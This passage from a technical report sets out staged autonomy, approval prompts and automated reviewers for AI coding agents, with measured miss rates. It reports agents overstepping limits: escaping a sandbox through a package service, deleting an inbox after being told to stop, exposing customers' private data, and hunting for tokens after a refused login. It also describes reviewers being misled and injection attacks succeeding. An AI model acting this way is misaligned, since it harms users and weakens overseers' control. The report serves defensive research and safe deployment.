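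Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments too | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
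| The user's original instructions and a log in time order too | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may also have helped, but the difference between the last two versions was small and could be due to chance. With both versions, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests in which the violation depended on a chain of several files.

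In a study where half the requests were unsafe, reviewers with the best prompt still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones. They also took twice as long as reviewers with the least detailed prompt. At 33 seconds per prompt, 20 prompts would take a developer 11 minutes, but 300 would take nearly three hours. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if there are few of them.

Before approving the push, the researcher should see the repository and branch, the changed files, any automatic jobs the push will start and the original request to fix the test. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends showing who requested the action, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of what would change.

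### Binding an approval to one action

Even a careful person's approval can fail if the agent then does something else. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions. A hijacked agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. Replying "yes" in a chat that the agent controls may meet neither condition.

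They borrow the second condition from European payment rules. When someone confirms an online payment, the confirmation code belongs to one amount and one payee, the payer sees both, and changing either makes the code invalid. A harness can treat an agent's request in a similar way:

1. It builds the prompt from the tool call itself, and puts any explanation from the agent in a separate area labelled as unverified.
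2. When the person approves, it stores a hash of the tool's name and arguments, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the text changes. It also stores an expiry time.
3. Just before running the action, it calculates the hash again. It refuses if the hash differs, if the time has passed or if the agent has already used the approval.

An expiry time on approvals matters because the situation can change while the request waits. A person who approves a push at noon might not approve it at midnight, after a colleague has changed the same branch. Limiting each approval to a single use stops an agent from repeating an action, such as a payment, that the person meant to permit once.

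A hash of the command's text doesn't cover the files the command depends on. "Run the tests" has the same hash before and after the agent rewrites a test. Approval for a push should include the commit's identifier, which Git calculates from the contents, so that any later edit requires a new approval. Approval for installing a package should include its exact version and checksum. Tests change too often for a person to approve each version, so the sandbox has to limit what they can do.

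Current products often tie approval less strictly to a specific action. Codex lets a user approve a type of action for the rest of a session, according to OpenAI, which reduces the number of prompts but also permits later actions the user hasn't seen. Kodathala and colleagues could test the link between approval and action in eight agent frameworks, and in four of them the action could change after approval.

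They also tested whether it matters who writes the text in the approval prompt, using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description of its action, and 98% when trusted software generated the description from the tool call. With the software's descriptions, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. People may behave differently from the models, but neither can refuse something that the description leaves out.

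### Who can judge a command

Anthropic could launch Claude Code with approval prompts because its typical user is a developer, who can read a shell command and knows what it might delete. Cowork is meant for general office work, and an office worker can't be expected to judge a command that finds and deletes temporary files on a disk. In Cowork's first version, therefore, no component outside the virtual machine could grant an exception.

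Clear wording and technical skill each only partly solve this problem. Yan's prompts described actions in plain language, but participants who saw every action still approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they were professionals.

A reviewer also must know the system the command will change. Grigorev approved Terraform's "destroy" command without realising that the agent had replaced the state file. A team can reduce such gaps in knowledge by sending each request to whoever is responsible for the affected system. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, for example, the engineer on call approves restarting a production service. For the bug fix, the researcher could approve the package, and a colleague who maintains the repository could approve the push.

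### Letting another model review the requests

An automated reviewer is a second model or classifier that approves, blocks or escalates the agent's requested actions in place of a person. It doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge what the user wanted.

In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead without a review. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic reports that the first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and that adding the second reduces this to 0.4% but lets more dangerous actions through.

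The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision, and keeps injected text in files and web pages away from it. But the classifier may be unable to tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to delete a particular job, for example, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

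When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If nobody is there, Claude Code ends the run.

Codex's version, Auto-review, examines only requests to cross a boundary, such as leaving the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions:

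| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Reviewed and denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewed and denied, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, a person would have answered 720 prompts instead of three. According to OpenAI, the action doesn't run if the review fails or times out.

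Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of overeager requests in a synthetic test. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, but users approve nearly everything, so this figure measures convenience more than safety. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it can't be relied on to catch a model that deliberately hides its intent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that commands matching an allow rule never reach the reviewer, so broad rules can remove the boundary it is meant to guard.

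### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17% of overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager and 990 are harmless. Auto mode would then

- catch 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 overeager actions, or about 8;
- miss 10 × 0.17 = 1.7, or about 2;
- block 990 × 0.004 = 3.96 harmless actions, or about 4.

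About two-thirds of its 12 blocks would be correct. If overeager actions are rarer, it misses fewer of them, but a larger share of its blocks are false alarms. The table below uses 10,000 actions to keep the numbers readable.

| Overeager actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
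| 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 40 | 2% |

In the case shown in the bottom row, 49 of every 50 blocks would be false alarms, so having a person check every block would recreate approval fatigue. Auto mode largely avoids this by returning the block to the agent, which usually finds another way. But a person who sees a block may have learned to dismiss it, and a team that tunes the classifier to block less will miss more of the few harmful actions.

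The 17% miss rate is uncertain. Auto mode missed about nine of 52 real actions, which would be consistent with a long-run rate between 9% and 30%. Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for the classifier to catch.

Other tests have given very different rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts, where the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it doesn't review edits inside the project.

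| Reviewer | What the test used | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety | 7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto mode | The dangerous commands that 1,053 testers reviewed | 11% |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
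| Auto mode | Ambiguous tasks by Ji and colleagues | 81% |

These reviewers are best at recognising plainly dangerous actions and worst at judging whether the user agreed to them. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, it might treat an instruction to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A vague instruction such as "fix the failing test" leaves more room for this mistake than one that specifies what the agent may change.

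An automated reviewer can still be better than a tired person. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

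### Logs that record the request behind an action

Reviewing logs can reveal which approvals were mistakes, but it can't prevent an action. The review needs a log that connects each action with the request that led to it. The harness's log can do this, but the operating system's can't.

Codex's logs also show whether a setting or a person approved each action, but OpenAI leaves log export off by default. If a team turns it on, Codex still hides the text of users' prompts unless the team chooses to include it, since prompts can contain source code and secrets. Without that text, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the user asked for a deletion. OpenAI includes the prompts for its own staff, which is reasonable if few people can read the logs.

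*Containing the Autonomous Operator* suggests giving the original request, the model's calls, the tool calls and the approvals one shared identifier. An investigator can then trace a deletion to its cause without matching timestamps across several logs. The volume of logs is still a problem. When an alert comes in, OpenAI has a model read the Codex logs before its security team sees the case.

Strong isolation can make live monitoring harder. Companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and administrators had to retrieve its event logs afterwards. A company that depends on live monitoring would have to set it up inside the virtual machine before relaxing any approval requirements.

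### Who may stop a run

Anyone who notices a problem needs the authority and the technical means to stop the agent. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff traced an alert to an evaluation that was misusing an internal service, but let the evaluation continue.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, pausing is now the default when staff can't show that an alert is false. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI is also building a system that ends an evaluation if the people paged don't respond, and tools that can halt every run of a given type. It plans to set out who may pause work, isolate a system and approve a restart.

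OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so agents might run for an hour before anyone has to stop them. A response in that time would have been fast enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but far too slow for PocketOS. The authority to stop an agent mainly protects against harm done during long runs. Only isolation, narrow credentials or blocking the action beforehand can prevent harm that takes seconds.

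A person must also be able to stop the agent without the model's cooperation, because a typed "stop" is only more text for the model to interpret. Yan describes an open-source agent that a safety researcher had told to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and continued when told to stop. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its processes, cuts its network connection and ends its sessions. On the researcher's laptop, this could mean killing the sandbox's entire process group and revoking the session credential for the push.

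### Approval first or boundary first

In an approval-first design, the agent can reach almost everything and a person checks what it does. In a boundary-first design, the agent works freely inside a limited area and needs approval only to leave it.

Approval-first designs need almost no setup. A person can also catch harm that a boundary permits, such as an agent discarding a colleague's uncommitted edits inside the workspace. But the protection depends on people continuing to read the prompts, and many turn some or all of them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

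A boundary protects the user even when nobody is paying attention, but it takes more work to configure and can have its own flaws. A careless approval can still let a command run outside the boundary, as with Claude Code's default sandbox.

Boundary-first is the better default, mainly because it leaves a person few enough prompts to review carefully. Suppose an agent runs 300 commands a day, and 7.2% of them need to leave the sandbox, as in OpenAI's illustration. A person would see about 22 prompts a day instead of 300, and could spend half a minute on each. With ten agents running in parallel, the same person would see 216 prompts a day, and reviewing them would take nearly two hours. An automated reviewer then becomes useful for the routine exceptions, while the person decides on the few that could do lasting harm.

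Early stages can rely more on approval because the agent does less. At Stage 3 it makes only a few kinds of request, somebody is usually watching, and the team doesn't yet know what the agent will ask for. Each refusal also helps the team decide where the boundary should be. At Stage 4, the team can add a narrow rule to permit a harmless request that keeps coming up, or remove the access that makes a recurring dangerous request possible.

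At Stage 5 nobody is there to answer approval requests. Codex has a setting for this that turns off the requests but keeps the sandbox on, so any action the sandbox doesn't permit fails. If the researcher leaves the bug fix running overnight with this setting and no network access, the agent can prepare and test a correction, but the push has to wait until morning.

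## What evidence should move an agent from one stage to the next?

Before leaving the bug-fix agent to work overnight, a team needs to know that the boundary holds whatever the agent does, and that the agent rarely does harm inside it. Checking the boundary is fairly quick. A script can try to write outside the workspace, read a stored key and contact a forbidden address, and every attempt should fail. Measuring the agent's behaviour takes much longer, because serious mistakes are rare, and a few dozen clean runs are weak evidence that they are rare enough.

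The table gives one way to combine both kinds of evidence. No published standard sets these thresholds, and a team with more to lose should choose stricter ones.

| Stage | Permitted actions | Boundary | Oversight | Tests to pass before moving up | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated computer | Any request; an emulator or a mock answers it | No request reaches a real system | Someone reads the transcripts | The agent does ordinary tasks and reports obstacles instead of looking for a way round them | There is no lower stage; the team changes the model, harness or instructions and repeats the tests |
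| 2. Disposable machine | Any command, on copied projects with fake secrets | A virtual machine with no direct or indirect network access | Scripts inspect the machine after each run; staff can stop every run at once | 300 clean runs on varied tasks, some with planted hazards | An attempt to leave the machine, or a kind of harm that Stage 1 can test for |
| 3. Reading the host | Listing, searching and reading permitted files | A restricted action layer with no shell and no access to keys | A person reads the agent's advice and makes any changes | The layer refuses every forbidden request in a prepared set; two weeks of ordinary use bring no unexplained requests | A secret reaches the model, or the agent keeps rephrasing a refused request |
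| 4. Confined workspace | Editing files and running commands in the workspace; other actions with approval | A sandbox, a narrow network policy, and backups the agent can't reach | A reviewer decides on exceptions | 3,000 clean runs with Stage 5 settings; successful rehearsals of stopping the agent and restoring a backup | A change outside the workspace, or harm from an approved action |
| 5. Unattended work | The same, except that actions needing approval fail | The same | Automatic limits and alerts; a person reads the log each morning | The same tests again after any change of model, harness, tool or instructions | Lasting harm, an alert nobody can explain, or an untested change |

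A run is clean if the agent does no lasting harm and does not try to bypass the boundary. A blocked attempt still counts as a failure, because the next one might succeed.

The 3,000 runs for Stage 5 can take place on disposable machines, as at Stage 2, rather than on the researcher's laptop. Meanwhile, the agent can do its daily work at Stage 4.

### The bug-fix agent moves up

Suppose the team first tests the agent at Stage 1 on 50 versions of a refused login. In three of them, the agent starts searching for another token. The team adds an instruction to stop and report the error, then tests the agent on 50 new versions, since the instruction might only work for the old ones. The agent reports the error every time.

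At Stage 2, the agent fixes bugs in copies of 300 repositories. In one run, a test's clean-up step follows a link and deletes a folder of decoy files outside the workspace. The write policy planned for Stage 4 would have blocked the deletion, so the team turns that policy on and restarts the count, and all 300 new runs finish without incident.

For two weeks at Stage 3, the agent reads the researcher's own repository and suggests corrections. Once, it asks for a file of keys mentioned in an error message, and the layer blocks the request. The agent doesn't try again, so the team records the request and keeps the agent at Stage 3. If the agent had tried ten times to open the same file under different names, the team would have moved it back to an earlier stage.

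At Stage 4 the researcher answers 90 approval requests in a month. Sixty are for downloads from the team's internal package store, which the team decides to permit without approval. The other 30 are for pushes, which still need a person's approval. Meanwhile, the 3,000 runs finish without a failure.

The agent moves to Stage 5. A few weeks later, the model's developer releases a new version. The team wants to use the new version, so it moves the agent back to Stage 4 and repeats the tests.

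### Published schemes for granting autonomy

Several organisations and researchers have published versions of these steps. They agree that access should grow gradually and be easy to withdraw, but differ in what they grade.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the October 2026 design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, grades each action by its type and by where it takes effect.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
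|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as opening a pull request | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the change |
| Act, such as restarting a service | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a service | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

An agent under this scheme has several levels of autonomy at once. The scheme suits cases like the PocketOS deletion, where the agent thought it was working in staging. Deleting the volume would have needed approval even in staging, and a check on the volume's actual location would have blocked the request outright.

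The scheme also limits how many changes an agent can make in a given period and how much it can spend. A "circuit breaker" hands the job to a person after repeated refusals, repeated failed repairs of the same object, or a change that doesn't reduce the problem it was meant to fix. These are good reasons to move an agent back a stage. But the paper doesn't explain what evidence would justify changing a cell from "needs approval" to "automatic", and it reports no measurements of how well the design works.

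*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from ExxonMobil that rates an agent's capability, from C1 to C5, separately from the autonomy it is allowed, from A1 to A5. An A2 agent only advises, much as at Stage 3. An A3 agent acts under supervision, as at Stage 4. An A4 agent pursues a goal within fixed limits without anyone approving each step, as at Stage 5.

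Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level they may consider. They then judge whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who is accountable for them. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Another system advises engineers on oil-field operations, where they review about 20,000 reports a year. It is capable of A3 but stays at A2 because installing the wrong equipment in a well is irreversible.

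The company can raise or lower either system's autonomy without rating its capability again. This is sensible when only the permission changes, but would be a mistake if somebody had also replaced the model.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which agents build and run scientific computations on shared clusters. The system has three levels. At "assist" the agent only makes suggestions, at "approve" (the default) it acts but needs confirmation for riskier steps, and at "autopilot" it acts alone. The agent can edit files in the user's project freely, but it has to ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory or submitting a job to the cluster. It has to ask about job submissions even if the user has turned off confirmation for ordinary commands.

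Of these schemes, Pegasus AI Studio has the clearest plan for collecting evidence. When a job fails, the system records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether they reran the job and how the rerun ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues want to use these records to decide which types of action could go ahead without approval, such as resubmitting a job after a repair. When they wrote the paper, they had collected no answers and moved no type of action to autopilot. The records would also miss some damage, because a user can truthfully answer that a suggestion worked without knowing that the agent deleted something along the way.

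Governments have given similar advice in more general terms. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends increasing agents' access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them. For now, it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) issued the guidance jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's own summary adds that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its users can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

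None of these schemes specifies how many clean runs an agent needs before it moves up, but they are more definite about when it should move down. ASD's ACSC and its partners want unexpected behaviour to trigger an automatic cut in permissions. In a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a similar rule in Amazon's guidance, under which an agent automatically loses autonomy after a security event. They argue that approval to deploy an agent can't be a single decision, because the agent's memory and surroundings keep changing.

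Cutting the agent's access automatically is the right default. If the alarm was false, the team loses a few hours of convenience, but a real problem can get much worse while staff debate whether to act. Moving the agent back to an earlier stage doesn't repair any damage, so the team also needs a plan for repairing it. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports on ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

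### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its tasks, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 such trials. The table also converts each bound into failures for an agent that does 50 tasks a day.

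| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate, with 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13 a day |
| 30 | 9.5% | About 5 a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 20 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 200 days |

The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with the trials, and the true rate may be much lower. The 95% means that an agent with a 1% failure rate would complete 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time, not that the agent has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

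A good agent can fail the test by bad luck. One that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. To have a 90% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, an agent must fail no more than about once in 28,000 tasks.

Rerunning the 300-trial test after a failure until a batch passes quickly weakens the test. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing one batch of 300, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten batches. The team can decide in advance to allow one failure, but it then needs about 475 trials for the 1% bound and 4,750 for the 0.1% bound. If the team changes the agent to fix the problem, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

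If each trial takes ten minutes, 3,000 trials need 500 hours of computer time, or about a day on 20 machines. Writing enough different tasks is harder than running the trials.

### Why the true risk may be higher

The formula assumes that every trial adds new information. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 tasks, each repeated ten times. If an agent that gets a task right once always gets it right, the repeats add nothing, and the team effectively has only 30 trials. The bound is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

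Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of repeats per task and r measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With ten repeats and r = 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, which gives a bound of about 5%. A team with a fixed budget therefore learns more from 300 tasks run once than from 30 tasks run ten times.

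Failures can also cluster after deployment. An agent that fails at 0.1% of its tasks and runs 50 a day would fail about 18 times a year. Those failures might be spread evenly, or they might all happen in one afternoon, when a shared service goes down and every copy of the agent tries the same bad workaround. Agents that can communicate make clustering worse, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

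The bound also holds only if the team notices every failure. In the sample of *OpenAgentSafety* runs that humans reviewed, the language-model judge flagged half as many unsafe runs as the reviewers did. If a judge misses half the failures, 300 runs with no flagged failures give a bound of 2%.

Attackers are a more serious problem, because they can keep trying. In the injection benchmark that Anthropic reports, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 0.1% for one attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. These figures don't show that adapting made any one attempt more effective, because repetition alone could explain the increase. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 9.5% of the time. But a low success rate per attempt can still mean a high rate per attacker, since about one attacker in 18 would get through if each had 100 attempts.

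An attacker can also pick a method that the trials didn't include. None of the 720 injection attempts against recent Claude models succeeded, which implies a success rate below about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, or below about 4% if only the 72 scenarios behind them count as independent. Neither bound applied to Rehberger's attack, which worked about 80% of the time.

New tasks weaken the bound for the same reason. After 3,000 clean bug fixes, a team has good evidence about bug fixes in similar repositories and very little about moving a database. When the type of task is new, the team should treat the agent as new too, at least until it has tested the agent in some trials.

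Trials on fresh machines also miss harm that builds up between sessions. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tests attacks in which malicious material enters in one session, stays in the harness and takes effect later. Across 279 cases, the full attack succeeded 25.8% of the time. The rate fell to 2.5% when the material didn't persist, and to 1.8% when a clean-up step came before the later session. Trials that all start with an empty memory would miss most of these attacks, so some trials should be sequences of sessions. At Stages 4 and 5, the team should also clear or check the agent's memory regularly.

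Failure rates from trials are most useful for harms the team can tolerate occasionally, such as a wrecked workspace with a good backup. Even one leaked production key every 200 days would be too many, and no realistic number of trials could show that the rate is much lower. Keeping the key where the agent can't reach it is better protection.

### Why a new model, harness or tool needs new tests

A clean record applies to the particular combination of model, harness, instructions and tools that was tested. Changing one of them can change the failure rate by more than the tests were designed to detect.

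After the July incident, OpenAI created an evaluation of how often models working on ExploitGym compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the simpler prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. A 100-fold change in the other direction could raise an agent's failure rate from 0.1% in its usual harness to 10% in a bare one.

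The size of this effect is uncertain. OpenAI doesn't publish the underlying rates, and its wording suggests that 100-fold is the best result, not the average. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so either could have caused the effect. Its report also refers to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and Codex's in another.

Other tests support the general point. *HarnessSafe* found that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.4 overall in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex, a difference of about 23 points. Across different models in Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7, a difference of 36 points. The choice of harness therefore mattered only somewhat less than the choice of model.

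No harness is safest in every case. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested Claude Opus in two harnesses on the same repository, which had a hazard planted in its setup instructions. Opus noticed the hazard in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 in Copilot CLI. Copilot CLI did better with a different model and a different attack. Small samples also call for caution, since ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

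A change in permissions can affect an agent's behaviour as well as its access. In one run in *V3AST-Bench*, the model Kimi-K3 was working in Codex when it realised that a change would let anyone download customers' private data. It considered stopping to ask, but its instructions told it to work autonomously and the approval setting was "never", so it concluded that asking "isn't really an option" and made the data public. In another run with the same instructions, Kimi-K3 decided that working autonomously didn't mean ignoring safety, and stopped.

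This matters most for the move from Stage 4 to Stage 5. The agent can reach the same files and commands in both stages, but being told that nobody is available may make it more willing to take risks. A month of good behaviour with a person on hand is incomplete evidence, so the 3,000 runs should use Stage 5 settings. The instructions should also state that stopping is an acceptable result.

Replacing the model can have an equally large effect. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, the rate of overstepping fell from 39% with Mythos 5 to 3.1% with Mythos 5.2, although some of the fall may be due to the models suspecting a test. A team that tested only Mythos 5 would probably be too cautious with Mythos 5.2. A team that tested only Mythos 5.2 and then switched to Mythos 5, perhaps because it was cheaper, could give the agent dangerously broad access.

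These rates come from scenarios with a weak boundary, so they don't predict how often either model would misbehave in ordinary work. Very few bug fixes offer the same opportunity to overstep, but if every task did, an agent doing 50 tasks a day would overstep about 20 times with Mythos 5 and once or twice with Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% is still much too high for a team to rely on the model not to overstep where the boundary is weak. A new model may also be better at finding gaps in the sandbox, so the team should repeat the boundary checks even if the model's behaviour has improved.

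Anthropic points out that a tool running on someone else's server can start behaving differently at any time after a user has approved it. It recommends trying such tools on fake data first. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes storing a fingerprint of each tool's description at approval and blocking the tool if the description changes. This does not catch a change in the tool's behavior if its description stays the same.

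Repeating 3,000 trials after every small update would leave little time for anything else. A team can reduce the number of updates by fixing the versions of its model, harness and tools, and updating them in batches. After each update, it can repeat the boundary checks and 300 trials within a few hours, use the agent at Stage 4, and run all 3,000 trials before returning to Stage 5. It should also keep the old combination available in case the new one does badly.

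### When an early stage needs the strongest isolation

Risk rises more or less steadily from stage 1 to stage 5 if the same agent does the same work throughout. But teams often use early stages to find out the most a model can do, and to do this they may remove its safeguards, give it more time and ask it to attack something.

The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation of this sort. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained administrator access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. Network controls then blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and it got out through the package service instead. An ordinary coding agent fixing a bug unattended would have been far less dangerous, although at a later stage.

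Stage 1 remains safe in this respect as long as every command is imaginary, but at Stage 2 the commands are real.

Isolation should therefore depend on what the agent could do if it tried, rather than on its stage. In ExxonMobil's framework, an agent's capability sets an upper limit on its autonomy. Capability should also set a minimum level of isolation. A model that can find unknown flaws in software needs a stronger boundary than one that can't, even if both are at Stage 2. So does a model with its safeguards off, or a large group of agents running for days.

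OpenAI's stricter isolation rules now likewise depend on how risky the code is, regardless of where in its research the code runs. For the bug-fix agent, a single virtual machine with no network is probably enough at Stage 2. If the agent's team wants to test whether the model can break out of that machine, it should put another boundary around the machine and monitor the test as it runs.

### The cost of moving too slowly

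Each extra week of testing also delays the benefits of wider access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and the company says its developers are more productive as a result. It argues that as agents take on work that used to need a whole team, the benefits lost by not using them can outweigh the risk, provided the potential damage is limited. The reasoning is sound, although Anthropic sells these agents and has an obvious interest in the conclusion.

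A rough calculation shows when a promotion is worthwhile. Suppose that moving from Stage 4 to Stage 5 saves two minutes of a person's time per task. The move pays for itself if

average cost of a failure < time saved per task ÷ failure rate.

After 300 clean trials, the team can assume a failure rate of no more than 1%, so the average failure must waste less than 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit rises to about 33 hours. Restoring a wrecked workspace from a backup might take an hour, which is within both limits. PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours, and the outage affected the entire company and its customers, so the total time lost in a failure of that kind would exceed even the 33-hour limit.

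At 50 tasks a day, the same team loses 100 minutes for each day it delays moving the agent to the next stage. Over three months, or about 60 working days, that would add up to 100 hours. This loss is predictable, and the team can end it at any time, unlike the damage from a leaked key or a deleted database.

Delay can also make people less safe. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permissions bypassed, and developers who find Stage 4 too slow may do the same, leaving them with neither the tests nor the boundary. New models also arrive every few months, so a team that takes half a year to test and approve one may finish just as it becomes obsolete.

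ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards improve. This is good advice for actions that nobody can undo, but applying it to every action would hold back a great deal of harmless work. A team can instead move each type of action to the next stage at its own pace, as Pegasus AI Studio intends to do. The bug-fix agent could edit and test on its own within weeks, because a backup covers most of what could go wrong, but a person would still approve each push.
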